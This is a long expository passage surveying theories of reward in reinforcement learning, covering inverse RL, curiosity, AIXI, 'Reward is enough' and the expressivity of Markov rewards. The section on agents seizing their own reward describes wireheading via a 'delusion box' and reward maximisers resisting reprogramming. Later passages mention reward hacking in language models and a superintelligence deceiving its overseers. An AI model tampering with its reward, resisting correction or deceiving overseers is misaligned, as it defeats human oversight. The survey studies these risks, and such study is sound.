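Kang also describes a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In a known environment with a known discount factor, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by Φ(s) minus the expected value of γΦ(s′), for some function Φ. Apart from the sign, this is the shaping rule of Ng, Harada and Russell. An observer can therefore recover a reward from behaviour except for the hints that a designer can safely add to it.

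An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less, since its choices show which action is best but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies the same.

Economists usually settle the question by fixing the reward of one action in every state. For example, a well-known model of when to replace bus engines takes the cost of a new engine as known. Kang calls this a normalisation, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. This choice still determines which reward the observer finds. If she assumes that standing still earns 0, she infers that the corridor agent gets +1 for leaving, but if she assumes that stepping right earns 0, she infers the penalties for standing still.

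More evidence can replace the assumption. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can identify the reward after seeing the same agent act with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. People can also provide evidence by saying which of two results they prefer, a method now common in training language models. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the ambiguity as unavoidable and proposes planning with an average of the rewards that fit the observed behavior.

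The observer must also know what the agent believes. An agent that stays in a room may want to be there, or it may think the door is locked. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs rather than goals. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win, and used the players' choices to infer which serves they thought worked.

### Useful rewards that may be wrong

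In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy an expert's performance without identifying her reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The return is then the sum of each feature's discounted total, with the same weights. A learner that matches all the expert's totals therefore earns the same return as she does, whatever the weights are. For the method to work, the known features must include every feature the expert cares about.

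The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters for routes, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

This success does not show that drivers maximise a reward, because the method assumes that they do. A reward of zero fits any behaviour, so finding a reward that fits is not evidence that someone has a goal. A stronger test is whether the inferred reward predicts what people do when circumstances change, and economists want it for such predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, estimated under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The model predicts that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most Danes, increase revenue and reduce emissions.

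### Rewards for learning

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent generates for itself, for example when it learns something new. Some of the earliest examples came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose agents included a world model, a network trained to predict what the agent would observe next. In a 1990 version, listed in a later survey (Schmidhuber, 2010), the intrinsic reward was proportional to the model's prediction error.

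Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a flaw when some events are random. Suppose a screen shows static, so the error stays at 0.5 however often the agent looks, while in a new room the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.2. An agent rewarded for error will end up watching the static. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, instead rewarded the expected improvement in the model's predictions. The agent then earns nothing for watching the static, but earns 0.2 and then 0.1 in the room, until there is no more to learn.

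Schmidhuber's curious system used four networks and an existing learning algorithm, Watkins's Q-learning. In an artificial environment with random events, it could do better than systems that explored by random search. Because a curiosity reward depends on what the agent knows, the agent receives different rewards in the same room on different visits. The problem is therefore a Markov decision process only if the state includes the agent's knowledge.

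In 2004 Satinder Singh, Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez used intrinsic rewards to build up skills. Their agent acted in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, buttons for music and a toy monkey. It rewarded itself for changes in light or sound that it had not predicted, and it learned a reusable skill for producing each change. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to other changes. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the music played in the dark, which took a long series of basic actions to arrange. An agent that already knew how to work the lights, music and bell learned to make the monkey cry out much faster than one rewarded only for the cry. Barto and his colleagues noted a parallel with dopamine neurons, which respond to novel stimuli until they become familiar.

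Later agents with intrinsic rewards reached record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which ordinary rewards are rare. Ady, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) that such agents still lack much of what people mean by curiosity. A reader who wants to know how a dark stain got on a wall in a novel looks for that fact, stops wanting it once she has found it, and goes back to the bookshop for a different book. An agent rewarded for novelty has no particular question to answer. Ady and colleagues built a simple agent that seeks specific targets, but they tested it only in a small grid world.

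### The best reward for a limited agent

In 2009 Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto defined what makes one reward better than another. They separated the reward, which the agent learns from, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h according to what the designer or evolution cares about. The best reward is the r that maximises

E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learns from r.

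For an agent with unlimited time and knowledge, no reward works better than its fitness, but a limited agent may do better with a different one. For example, if the corridor agent has γ = 0 and gets only +1 for leaving, it has no reason to move from the first cell. If it also gets +0.5 for each step to the right, it walks straight out. The same reward kept the agent with γ = 0.9 inside forever, so whether a reward is well designed depends on the agent that uses it.

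The researchers searched for the best rewards in simulated worlds. In one, fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward they found also favoured quenching thirst, although thirst did not count towards fitness. In another world, food appeared in boxes only later in life, and the best reward encouraged the agent to open boxes before they contained any.

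These results suggest how evolution could have produced animals that enjoy play or exploration for its own sake. They also qualify the advice to reward only what the designer wants achieved. But finding the best reward takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to simulate whole lifetimes to evaluate each candidate. She also still has to supply the fitness function.

### Rewards from the body's needs

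Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning (2014) derives an animal's reward from its internal state. The body has set points for quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, and the drive D measures how far the body is from them. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

In an example with one quantity, the set point is 10, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a meal raises the level by 3. At a level of 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 9, so the reward is 27. At a level of 8, the reward is 3, and at 10 it is −9.

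If D₀ is the present drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow, the return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping its future drives as small as possible. An animal that regulates its body would therefore act like one that maximises this reward, which removes much of the conflict between Ashby's view and Klopf's.

The theory revives Hull's idea that reward is a reduction in drive. Experiments had cast doubt on that idea by showing that hungry rats would run for saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin answer that an animal cannot wait for digestion, so it estimates the effect of food from its taste, and saccharin tastes like nourishing food.

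The standard model needs no change. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that hunger can be treated as part of the environment, much as Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors. But the set points are still given, and the theory does little to explain goals that serve no bodily need.

### Goals as inputs

In 1993 Leslie Kaelbling described an algorithm that takes the goal as an input, so that an agent can switch goals without learning from scratch. For each state, action and possible goal state, it learns how many steps the agent will need to reach that goal. It can therefore use a single walk from the first cell of a corridor to the third to learn about reaching the second cell too.

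This is now called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In Gershman's notation, the reward for goal g is R_g(s) = 1 if s = g and 0 otherwise, and each goal has its own value function V_g. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate these values from a state and a goal, so that it could also estimate them for goals it had not been trained on. Two years later, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues found a way to learn from failed attempts. If a robot misses its target, the program also stores the attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended up.

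These methods combine the traditions of target states and rewards. The user describes a target state, and a fixed rule turns the description into a reward. But people set themselves many goals that a target state cannot describe.

### Games as programs

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represent a goal as a program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. They argue for this richer way of writing goals with the example of a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

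To collect goals, the researchers put volunteers in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated 98 games by hand into a language based on one that planning programs use. Each program describes events to look for, such as throwing a ball from the rug so that it lands in the bin, and gives rules for scoring them. An interpreter reads the player's actions in order and tracks how far each event has progressed, so it can reward sequences that can't be detected from any single state.

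The games shared parts. The five most common structures made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. The volunteers also used common sense about objects; for example, nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program to invent new games. It learned to score games by comparing the human games with versions the researchers had randomly damaged, then searched for varied games with high scores. A hundred other people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same general types as human ones received similar ratings on all seven measures. Generated games of types no volunteer had invented scored about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about a point lower for being understandable and for being fun to play. The raters often disagreed, so the study could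 have missed small differences.

The study shows that a reward can capture human goals much richer than reaching a place. It does not show that people's goals are rewards, because the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They admit that it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

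### Goals that define what matters

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a list of states and then assigns rewards to them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) object to this order, since the differences that matter between situations depend on the goal. Someone walking to a park can ignore the choice of route, but if she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish routes that pass the café from those that don't.

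Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. They group distributions that the agent ranks equally into "telic states", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. The goal therefore determines what the agent prefers and which states it needs to distinguish.

This definition covers instructions that no utility function can represent, such as taking the fastest plan whose risk of falling into the pit is at most 5%. It can do so because it drops the axioms that make utilities possible, but without them it places few limits on what an agent might prefer. It also does not explain where the ranking comes from.

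Gershman's proposal concerns how an agent chooses its goals. He suggests that it should choose those it expects to go better than predicted. If V_g is the value the agent can actually obtain with goal g, and V̂_g is its current estimate, the discounted sum of future temporal-difference errors is

U_g = V_g − V̂_g.

The sum simplifies because each error is a reward plus a shaping term with the estimate as its potential, and the intermediate terms cancel. U_g and V_g therefore favour the same policy as long as the agent pursues one goal and its estimate stays fixed. They differ when the agent compares goals, as in this example.

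| Goal | Value it can obtain | Value it expects | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Within reach | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the goal within reach. As it learns, its estimate rises, U falls towards zero, and it looks for something else. It also can't gain by declaring everything rewarding, because its predictions would rise to match, whereas Klopf needed a special rule to prevent a similar exploit in his neurons.

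Gershman cites experiments with four- and five-year-olds. When adults asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adults suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to choose ones they had to jump for. The result fits his theory but also Schmidhuber's curiosity and other rewards for improvement, so it is not evidence for prediction errors in particular.

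It is also unclear how an agent could calculate U. If it already knew that a goal would go better than it predicted, it could correct the prediction, and U would be zero. The theory therefore requires the agent to have some other way of anticipating results that its predictions do not yet reflect. Gershman acknowledges that he has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

He also notes that one can rewrite any agent of this kind as an ordinary Markov decision process by adding its current goal and internal condition to the state. The rule for choosing goals then supplies the reward, and the agent did not choose that rule.

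## Reward as a general theory of intelligence, 1995–2024

While some researchers asked where rewards come from, others took the reward as given and asked how much of intelligence it could explain. Their claims grew from a definition of sensible action in 1995 to the hypothesis, in 2021, that maximising reward accounts for every ability associated with intelligence.

### Rational agents

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) presents the whole field as the design of rational agents. An ideal rational agent always takes the action it expects to score best on a performance measure chosen by its designer, given what it has observed so far and its built-in knowledge. Rationality depends on expected results, not actual ones, so someone who crosses an empty road has not acted irrationally even if a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and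 kills them.

The definition concerns actions rather than thoughts. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) contrasts it with three other aims of AI research: thinking as people do, acting as people do, and thinking by the laws of logic.

Russell and Norvig did not require the performance measure to be a sum of rewards, or specify how an agent should form expectations about a world it knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter proposed a complete answer in 2000.

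### AIXI

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), starts from the premise that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility. Bellman's equation already tells an agent how to act if it knows the probability of every result. Hutter's agent, AIXI, does not know these probabilities, so it uses a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate. The weight of a history h, meaning everything the agent has done, observed and received so far, is

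ξ(h) = Σ 2⁻ˡ,

summed over all programs that would have produced the same observations and rewards in response to the same actions. Here l is the length of a program in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The value of taking action a after history h is then

V(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · [r + maxᵦ V(h′, b)],

where o is the next observation, r is the next reward, h′ is the history with this step added, and ξ(o, r | h, a) is the probability the mixture gives to that observation and reward. The sum runs over all possible observations and rewards, and the calculation stops at a fixed horizon. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This is Bellman's equation with the whole history in place of the state.

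Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts 0, AIXI expects a reward of 8/9, or about 0.89. If AIXI presses the button and gets nothing, it drops the shorter program and relies on the longer one. AIXI gives simpler explanations more weight but keeps every explanation that fits, an idea Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction.

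No computer can run AIXI. To calculate ξ exactly, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action, but it takes time on the order of t · 2ˡ. If l is only 100, that is more than 10³⁰ times t. Researchers later built rough approximations that learned tic-tac-toe, a version of Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

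In AIXI, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change what the agent has reason to do. AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If death is worth 0, an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 has a reason to stay alive, but subtracting 1 from every reward gives it a reason to die. As in the corridor, the shift matters because the agent can affect how many rewards it receives.

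### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ideas to grade agents. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then needed a way to give goals to very different agents. Building in the goal would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would not work for a dog. They chose rewards, as animal trainers do. Their measure is

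Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ · V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

One simple environment is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Guessing one head wins half the time with fair coins, but an agent that notices a bias can do better. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a fairly complex one. They rank it below a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

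The measure is uncomputable because K is uncomputable. Finding the shortest description of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that never stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every regularity.

AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this is unsurprising because the measure and the agent use the same weights. The weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for reasonable languages, but in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the language is badly chosen. The measure also assumes that rewards can express the goals that matter.

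### An agent that seizes its own reward

AIXI is separate from its environment, which can affect it only through observations and rewards. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so it might be able to tamper with the equipment that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its own observations, including the reward, with anything it chooses.

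Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has such a box, and let r be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent can set its reward to 1 forever. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum in a world without a box. The first figure is larger when

P > 1/(2 − r).

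An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that it has one. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure, and exploration can make it that sure.

Giving the agent a target state instead of a reward does not help if the agent recognises the target by its observations, because it can use the box to display the target. An agent that aims to predict its observations will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

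They then let the environment alter the agent's program. In the simplified case they analysed, an ideal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box guarantees it full reward as long as its program stays intact. Such an agent would have reason to resist anyone who tried to reprogram it.

Sutton and Barto by convention draw the reward outside the agent, but this does not stop a capable agent from tampering with the hardware that produces the reward.

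Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but he accepts the problem and proposes a remedy. The agent first infers a model of the world from its observations, and its utility then depends on the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He believes they are resting in the kitchen although he can't see or hear them, and deceiving himself about them would not make them happier. Such an agent would avoid the box because using it would make the agent's model less accurate. But the designer must describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will match something in that model. Hibbard demonstrated the approach with two small examples and did not prove that it works in general.

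*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes an agent that treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function it cannot observe, instead of maximizing the reward itself. A sensor that always reports 1 provides no such evidence. The agent could still have an incentive to collect misleading evidence that makes its situation look good, so the paper also restricts it to actions that it does not expect to shift its beliefs about the utility function in a particular direction.

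These arguments apply to an ideal agent that works out the consequences of every action in advance. A Q-learning agent that has never tried the box has not learned to prefer it. The danger grows as agents become better at planning, and milder forms of the problem have appeared in language models trained with rewards.

### From the reward hypothesis to a theory of AI

In 2004 Sutton posted what he called the reward hypothesis on his website. Bowling and colleagues quote him as proposing that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

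The hypothesis becomes much more ambitious when combined with the work of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If having a goal means maximising reward, then intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximise reward. Reinforcement learning studies how to maximise reward, so a complete solution to that problem would also be a complete solution to AI.

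This does not imply that any existing algorithm is good enough. In his interview with Stephen Hanson, published by AIhub, Sutton described reward as enough to specify the problem, but not to solve it. For example, an agent needs a model of its world, though trying to get more reward can lead it to build one.

The conclusion depends on both premises. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate offer a mathematical refutation, one of several formal tests of which goals a reward can express. McCarthy's definition is also open to question, because Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, although nobody could observe its intelligence.

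### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, all researchers at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as means of maximising reward. This hypothesis is about the abilities an agent will develop in pursuing any one of many possible goals, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal.

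The argument starts from the complexity of the natural world, in which even a simple goal requires many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. An agent that maximises its reward in such a world must therefore have these abilities, although nobody rewards them separately.

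Silver and colleagues next argue that the choice of reward matters surprisingly little, because many different rewards would call for similar abilities. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, invent machines, persuade people to help or set up a company.

Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward could replace these objectives and explain more about each ability.

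| Ability | Usual separate objective | How it could serve a general reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Label images correctly | Mistaking a crocodile for a log costs a swimmer more than a walker |
| Social intelligence | Find an equilibrium of a game | An agent that predicts others can also profit from their mistakes |
| Language | Predict text | Warnings, instructions and negotiation can bring food or prevent harm |
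| Generalisation | Transfer a solution between separate tasks | A fruit-eating animal meets new trees every day |
| Imitation | Copy a teacher's recorded actions | A baby can learn from its mother without access to her exact movements |

The argument so far applies to any agent that maximises reward well, however it came to do so. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich enough environment will acquire general intelligence in practice. They offer no guarantee of how much experience it would need.

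### The evidence from games

Their main evidence came from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers to estimate values or choose actions. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. DQN combined Watkins's Q-learning with a neural network, a combination the convergence theorem does not cover. To keep learning stable, the program stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, much as Watkins and Dayan had suggested reusing the cards in their imaginary game. It also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, so that the targets did not change with every update.

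AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each position, its network estimated the chance of winning and the probability that each move was best. A search through possible continuations used these estimates to find better moves, and the program then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game. This resembles Howard's policy iteration, because the search improves the policy and the games evaluate it. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

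| Program | Reward | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Changes in score, limited to the range from −1 to +1 | 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play | More than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games |
| AlphaGo Zero | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 4.9 million games in three days | Won 100–0 against the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | About 44 million games in nine hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the chess program Stockfish |

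Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned all of these from wins and losses alone. Silver and colleagues take this as a small-scale example of many abilities arising from one reward.

DQN and AlphaZero are good evidence that a simple reward can produce skills nobody specified. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because their methods, though general, trained a new network for each game. AlphaZero also received the rules, so it could look ahead with a perfect model of the game. MuZero, a successor published in 2020, did without this advantage, learning its own model and matching AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. Even so, chess provides a ready-made numerical reward, and a program can play millions of games without damaging anything. DQN scored nothing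 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that reward drives intelligence but deny that a single number is enough. They argue that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective, such as speed, energy use and safety.

Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose plan A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, C always gets 4, while the better of A and B gets at least 5. A designer who wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose C, but C never has the highest weighted sum.

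A defender can reply that the designer could record both scores in the state and give a single reward at the end, equal to the lower of the two. C then receives 4 and the others receive 0. If the designer cares only about averages over many runs, C is not even the best choice, because tossing a coin to choose between A and B averages 5 on both scores. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, not against every scalar reward. A designer who puts safety ahead of any gain in speed is a harder case. No utility function can represent that ordering over all possible combinations of scores, though a large enough penalty can reproduce it for a finite list of plans.

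Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off hunger for hours or days, and they find no brain signal that could serve as one reward for everything. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, however, one reward can combine several needs if the state includes the condition of the body. The biological evidence therefore shows that animals have several needs, but it does not rule out combining them in a single reward.

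Silver and colleagues had treated problems with several objectives as special cases of the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues argue that problems with a single reward are the special case, since a single number is a vector of length one. Each side is right about a different stage of decision-making. An agent has to settle on one action, and if its choices are consistent enough, a single number can represent them. But that number does not record how the agent traded one objective against another. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, and people can check which trade-off led to a bad decision.

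This matters most for safety. The pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine makes paperclips at humanity's expense. Vamplew and colleagues find it worrying that a paper calling for general AI does not discuss this. Their objection does not make the hypothesis less likely to be true, and if anything, an agent that founds companies to collect pebbles is more alarming if Silver and colleagues are right. Separate objectives would not remove the danger, and Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

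### The charge of circularity

Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, the claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence is hardly a discovery. Finding a reward that fits an animal's behaviour does not support the claim, because every behaviour maximises some reward. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha separates reward from pleasure with the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later goal. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whether the athlete trains or stays at home, her choice can be explained by how rewarding the goal was.

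Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it. They make the much stronger prediction that abilities will appear without rewards specific to them. It would be a discovery if an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles learned to negotiate. But if it never did, a defender could reply that its environment was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. The hypothesis can be tested only if someone specifies the environment, the algorithm and the amount of experience in advance.

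Hanson raised an objection first made against Skinner's account of language. A child who says "we go to the store" may keep saying it after her mother corrects her, and it is hard to identify the reward that eventually teaches her the past tense. Sutton replied that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it studies what happens inside the agent, though he admitted he had not looked closely at the old controversy. This addresses the complaint that behaviourists ignored the mind, but Sutton did not identify the child's reward. Silver and colleagues' view implies that she would learn grammar because being understood gets her other things she wants.

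### Active inference

Some researchers think that a theory of goal-directed behaviour can do without reward altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel proposed that agents act to make their observations match their expectations. The quantity they minimise, called free energy, is

F = −log p(o) + D.

Here p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to its observation o, so −log p(o) measures surprise. D, which is never negative, measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of that observation are from the best beliefs its model allows. The agent can reduce D by revising its beliefs, which is perception. It can reduce surprise by acting to change what it observes. For example, an animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can move into the sun.

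Friston and colleagues tested the idea on a standard problem, in which a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill and must first back up the opposite slope. They first put the agent in an artificial environment that guided the car to its destination, until the agent expected this kind of motion. In the ordinary valley, the agent then acted to fulfil its expectations and reached the top. It never received a reward, but the researchers had built the goal into its training environment.

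Silver and colleagues accept that minimising surprise may produce several natural abilities, but object that it does not produce an agent that people can direct towards many different goals. Achieving checkmate, for instance, may require tactics unrelated to avoiding surprise. A supporter of active inference can reply that the agent could expect to win, so that losing would be surprising.

That reply brings the theories close together. If an agent in the corridor expects to be outside with probability 0.9 and inside with probability 0.1, being outside is less surprising by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. An agent that received 2.2 more reward for being outside would have the same preference. More generally, setting the reward for an observation o to log p(o) turns expectations into rewards. The main difference is then how the agent handles uncertainty, since in later versions of active inference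 it also favours actions that provide information. A designer still has to explain where the agent's expectations come from, just as a reinforcement learning theorist has to explain where rewards come from.

### Human conduct without reward

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject reward as an explanation of how people decide. The group included Haas, and most of its members worked at Google DeepMind, the successor to the laboratory that produced "Reward is enough". In their theory, people act as if answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

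Leibo and colleagues model the brain's answers on a language model, which continues a text with words that are likely to come next. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, or the banana if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him. They call this predictive pattern completion. Alice can have goals, such as becoming famous, but these are descriptions in her memory that influence what comes next, not quantities she maximises. With enough repetition, a remembered rule becomes part of the predictive network, and she follows it without recalling it.

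Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people and that reward theories can fit all the same facts, but they argue that pattern completion is simpler. Both theories need a network that holds common sense about the world, but a reward theory also needs a reward function, which is notoriously hard to specify. Leibo and colleagues also think pattern completion better explains where tastes come from. People who grow up with Mongolian folk music tend to come to prefer it, so their behaviour shapes their preferences, whereas a reward theory normally derives behaviour from preferences. Reward theorists can add a slow process that sets the rewards and a fast one that learns from them, which Leibo and colleagues compare to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets.

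The theory's advantage in simplicity is smaller than it looks. Leaving out the reward function removes one component, but the predictive network has to contain an enormous amount of information about how people behave. If people originally acted as they did because of rewards, the network has learned the effects of those rewards, but this does not explain them. Norms in the theory also depend on approval and disapproval, which a reward theorist would count as rewards. In the 2023 discussion, Sutton and Haas described moral behaviour as partly a response to social acceptance.

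Animals are a better test because they have no written culture to imitate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine. The monkeys that came to prefer a picture after stimulation of their dopamine neurons had no examples of other monkeys choosing it. A theory of learning from reward directly predicts this change in preference.

Leibo and colleagues made a stronger argument when they observed that the most capable AI of 2024 had come from imitating human language on a vast scale, not from agents that began with nothing but a reward. Silver and colleagues had expected imitation to be limited to what people already do, and had argued that an agent needs to act and see the results to go further. Developers of language models have since combined the two approaches, training first on human text and then on rewards.

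## Which goals a reward can express, 2019–2026

Nobody could prove or refute Sutton's reward hypothesis as he first stated it, because he had not defined what a goal is. From 2019, researchers proposed exact definitions and worked out which goals a reward can express under each.

The simplest definition of a goal is a single desired policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the hypothesis is then true, because the designer can give +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, so this reward is a correction, like a label in supervised learning. It also scores other policies by how often they match the desired one rather than by how good their results are.

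### Two aisles and four inequalities

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied whether Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step, can express three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found goals that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels along an east aisle and a west aisle in turn, and can keep left or right in each. The designer doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it's the same in both aisles. The choice doesn't affect which aisle comes next.

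Let E(left) be the total discounted reward from all the robot's trips along the east aisle if it keeps left there, and define E(right), W(left) and W(right) in the same way. The robot's choices don't affect which trips it makes, so the return of each policy is the sum of one E term and one W term. Each consistent policy must have a higher return than each inconsistent one, which gives four requirements.

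| Return of an acceptable policy | | Return of an unacceptable policy |
|---|---|---|
| E(left) + W(left) | > | E(left) + W(right) |
| E(left) + W(left) | > | E(right) + W(left) |
| E(right) + W(right) | > | E(left) + W(right) |
| E(right) + W(right) | > | E(right) + W(left) |

The left-hand and right-hand columns both add up to 2E(left) + 2E(right) + 2W(left) + 2W(right). Together, the four requirements would make this sum greater than itself, so they cannot all hold. The first and last rows conflict directly. Under the first, keeping left in the west aisle must earn more than keeping right, and under the last it must earn less.

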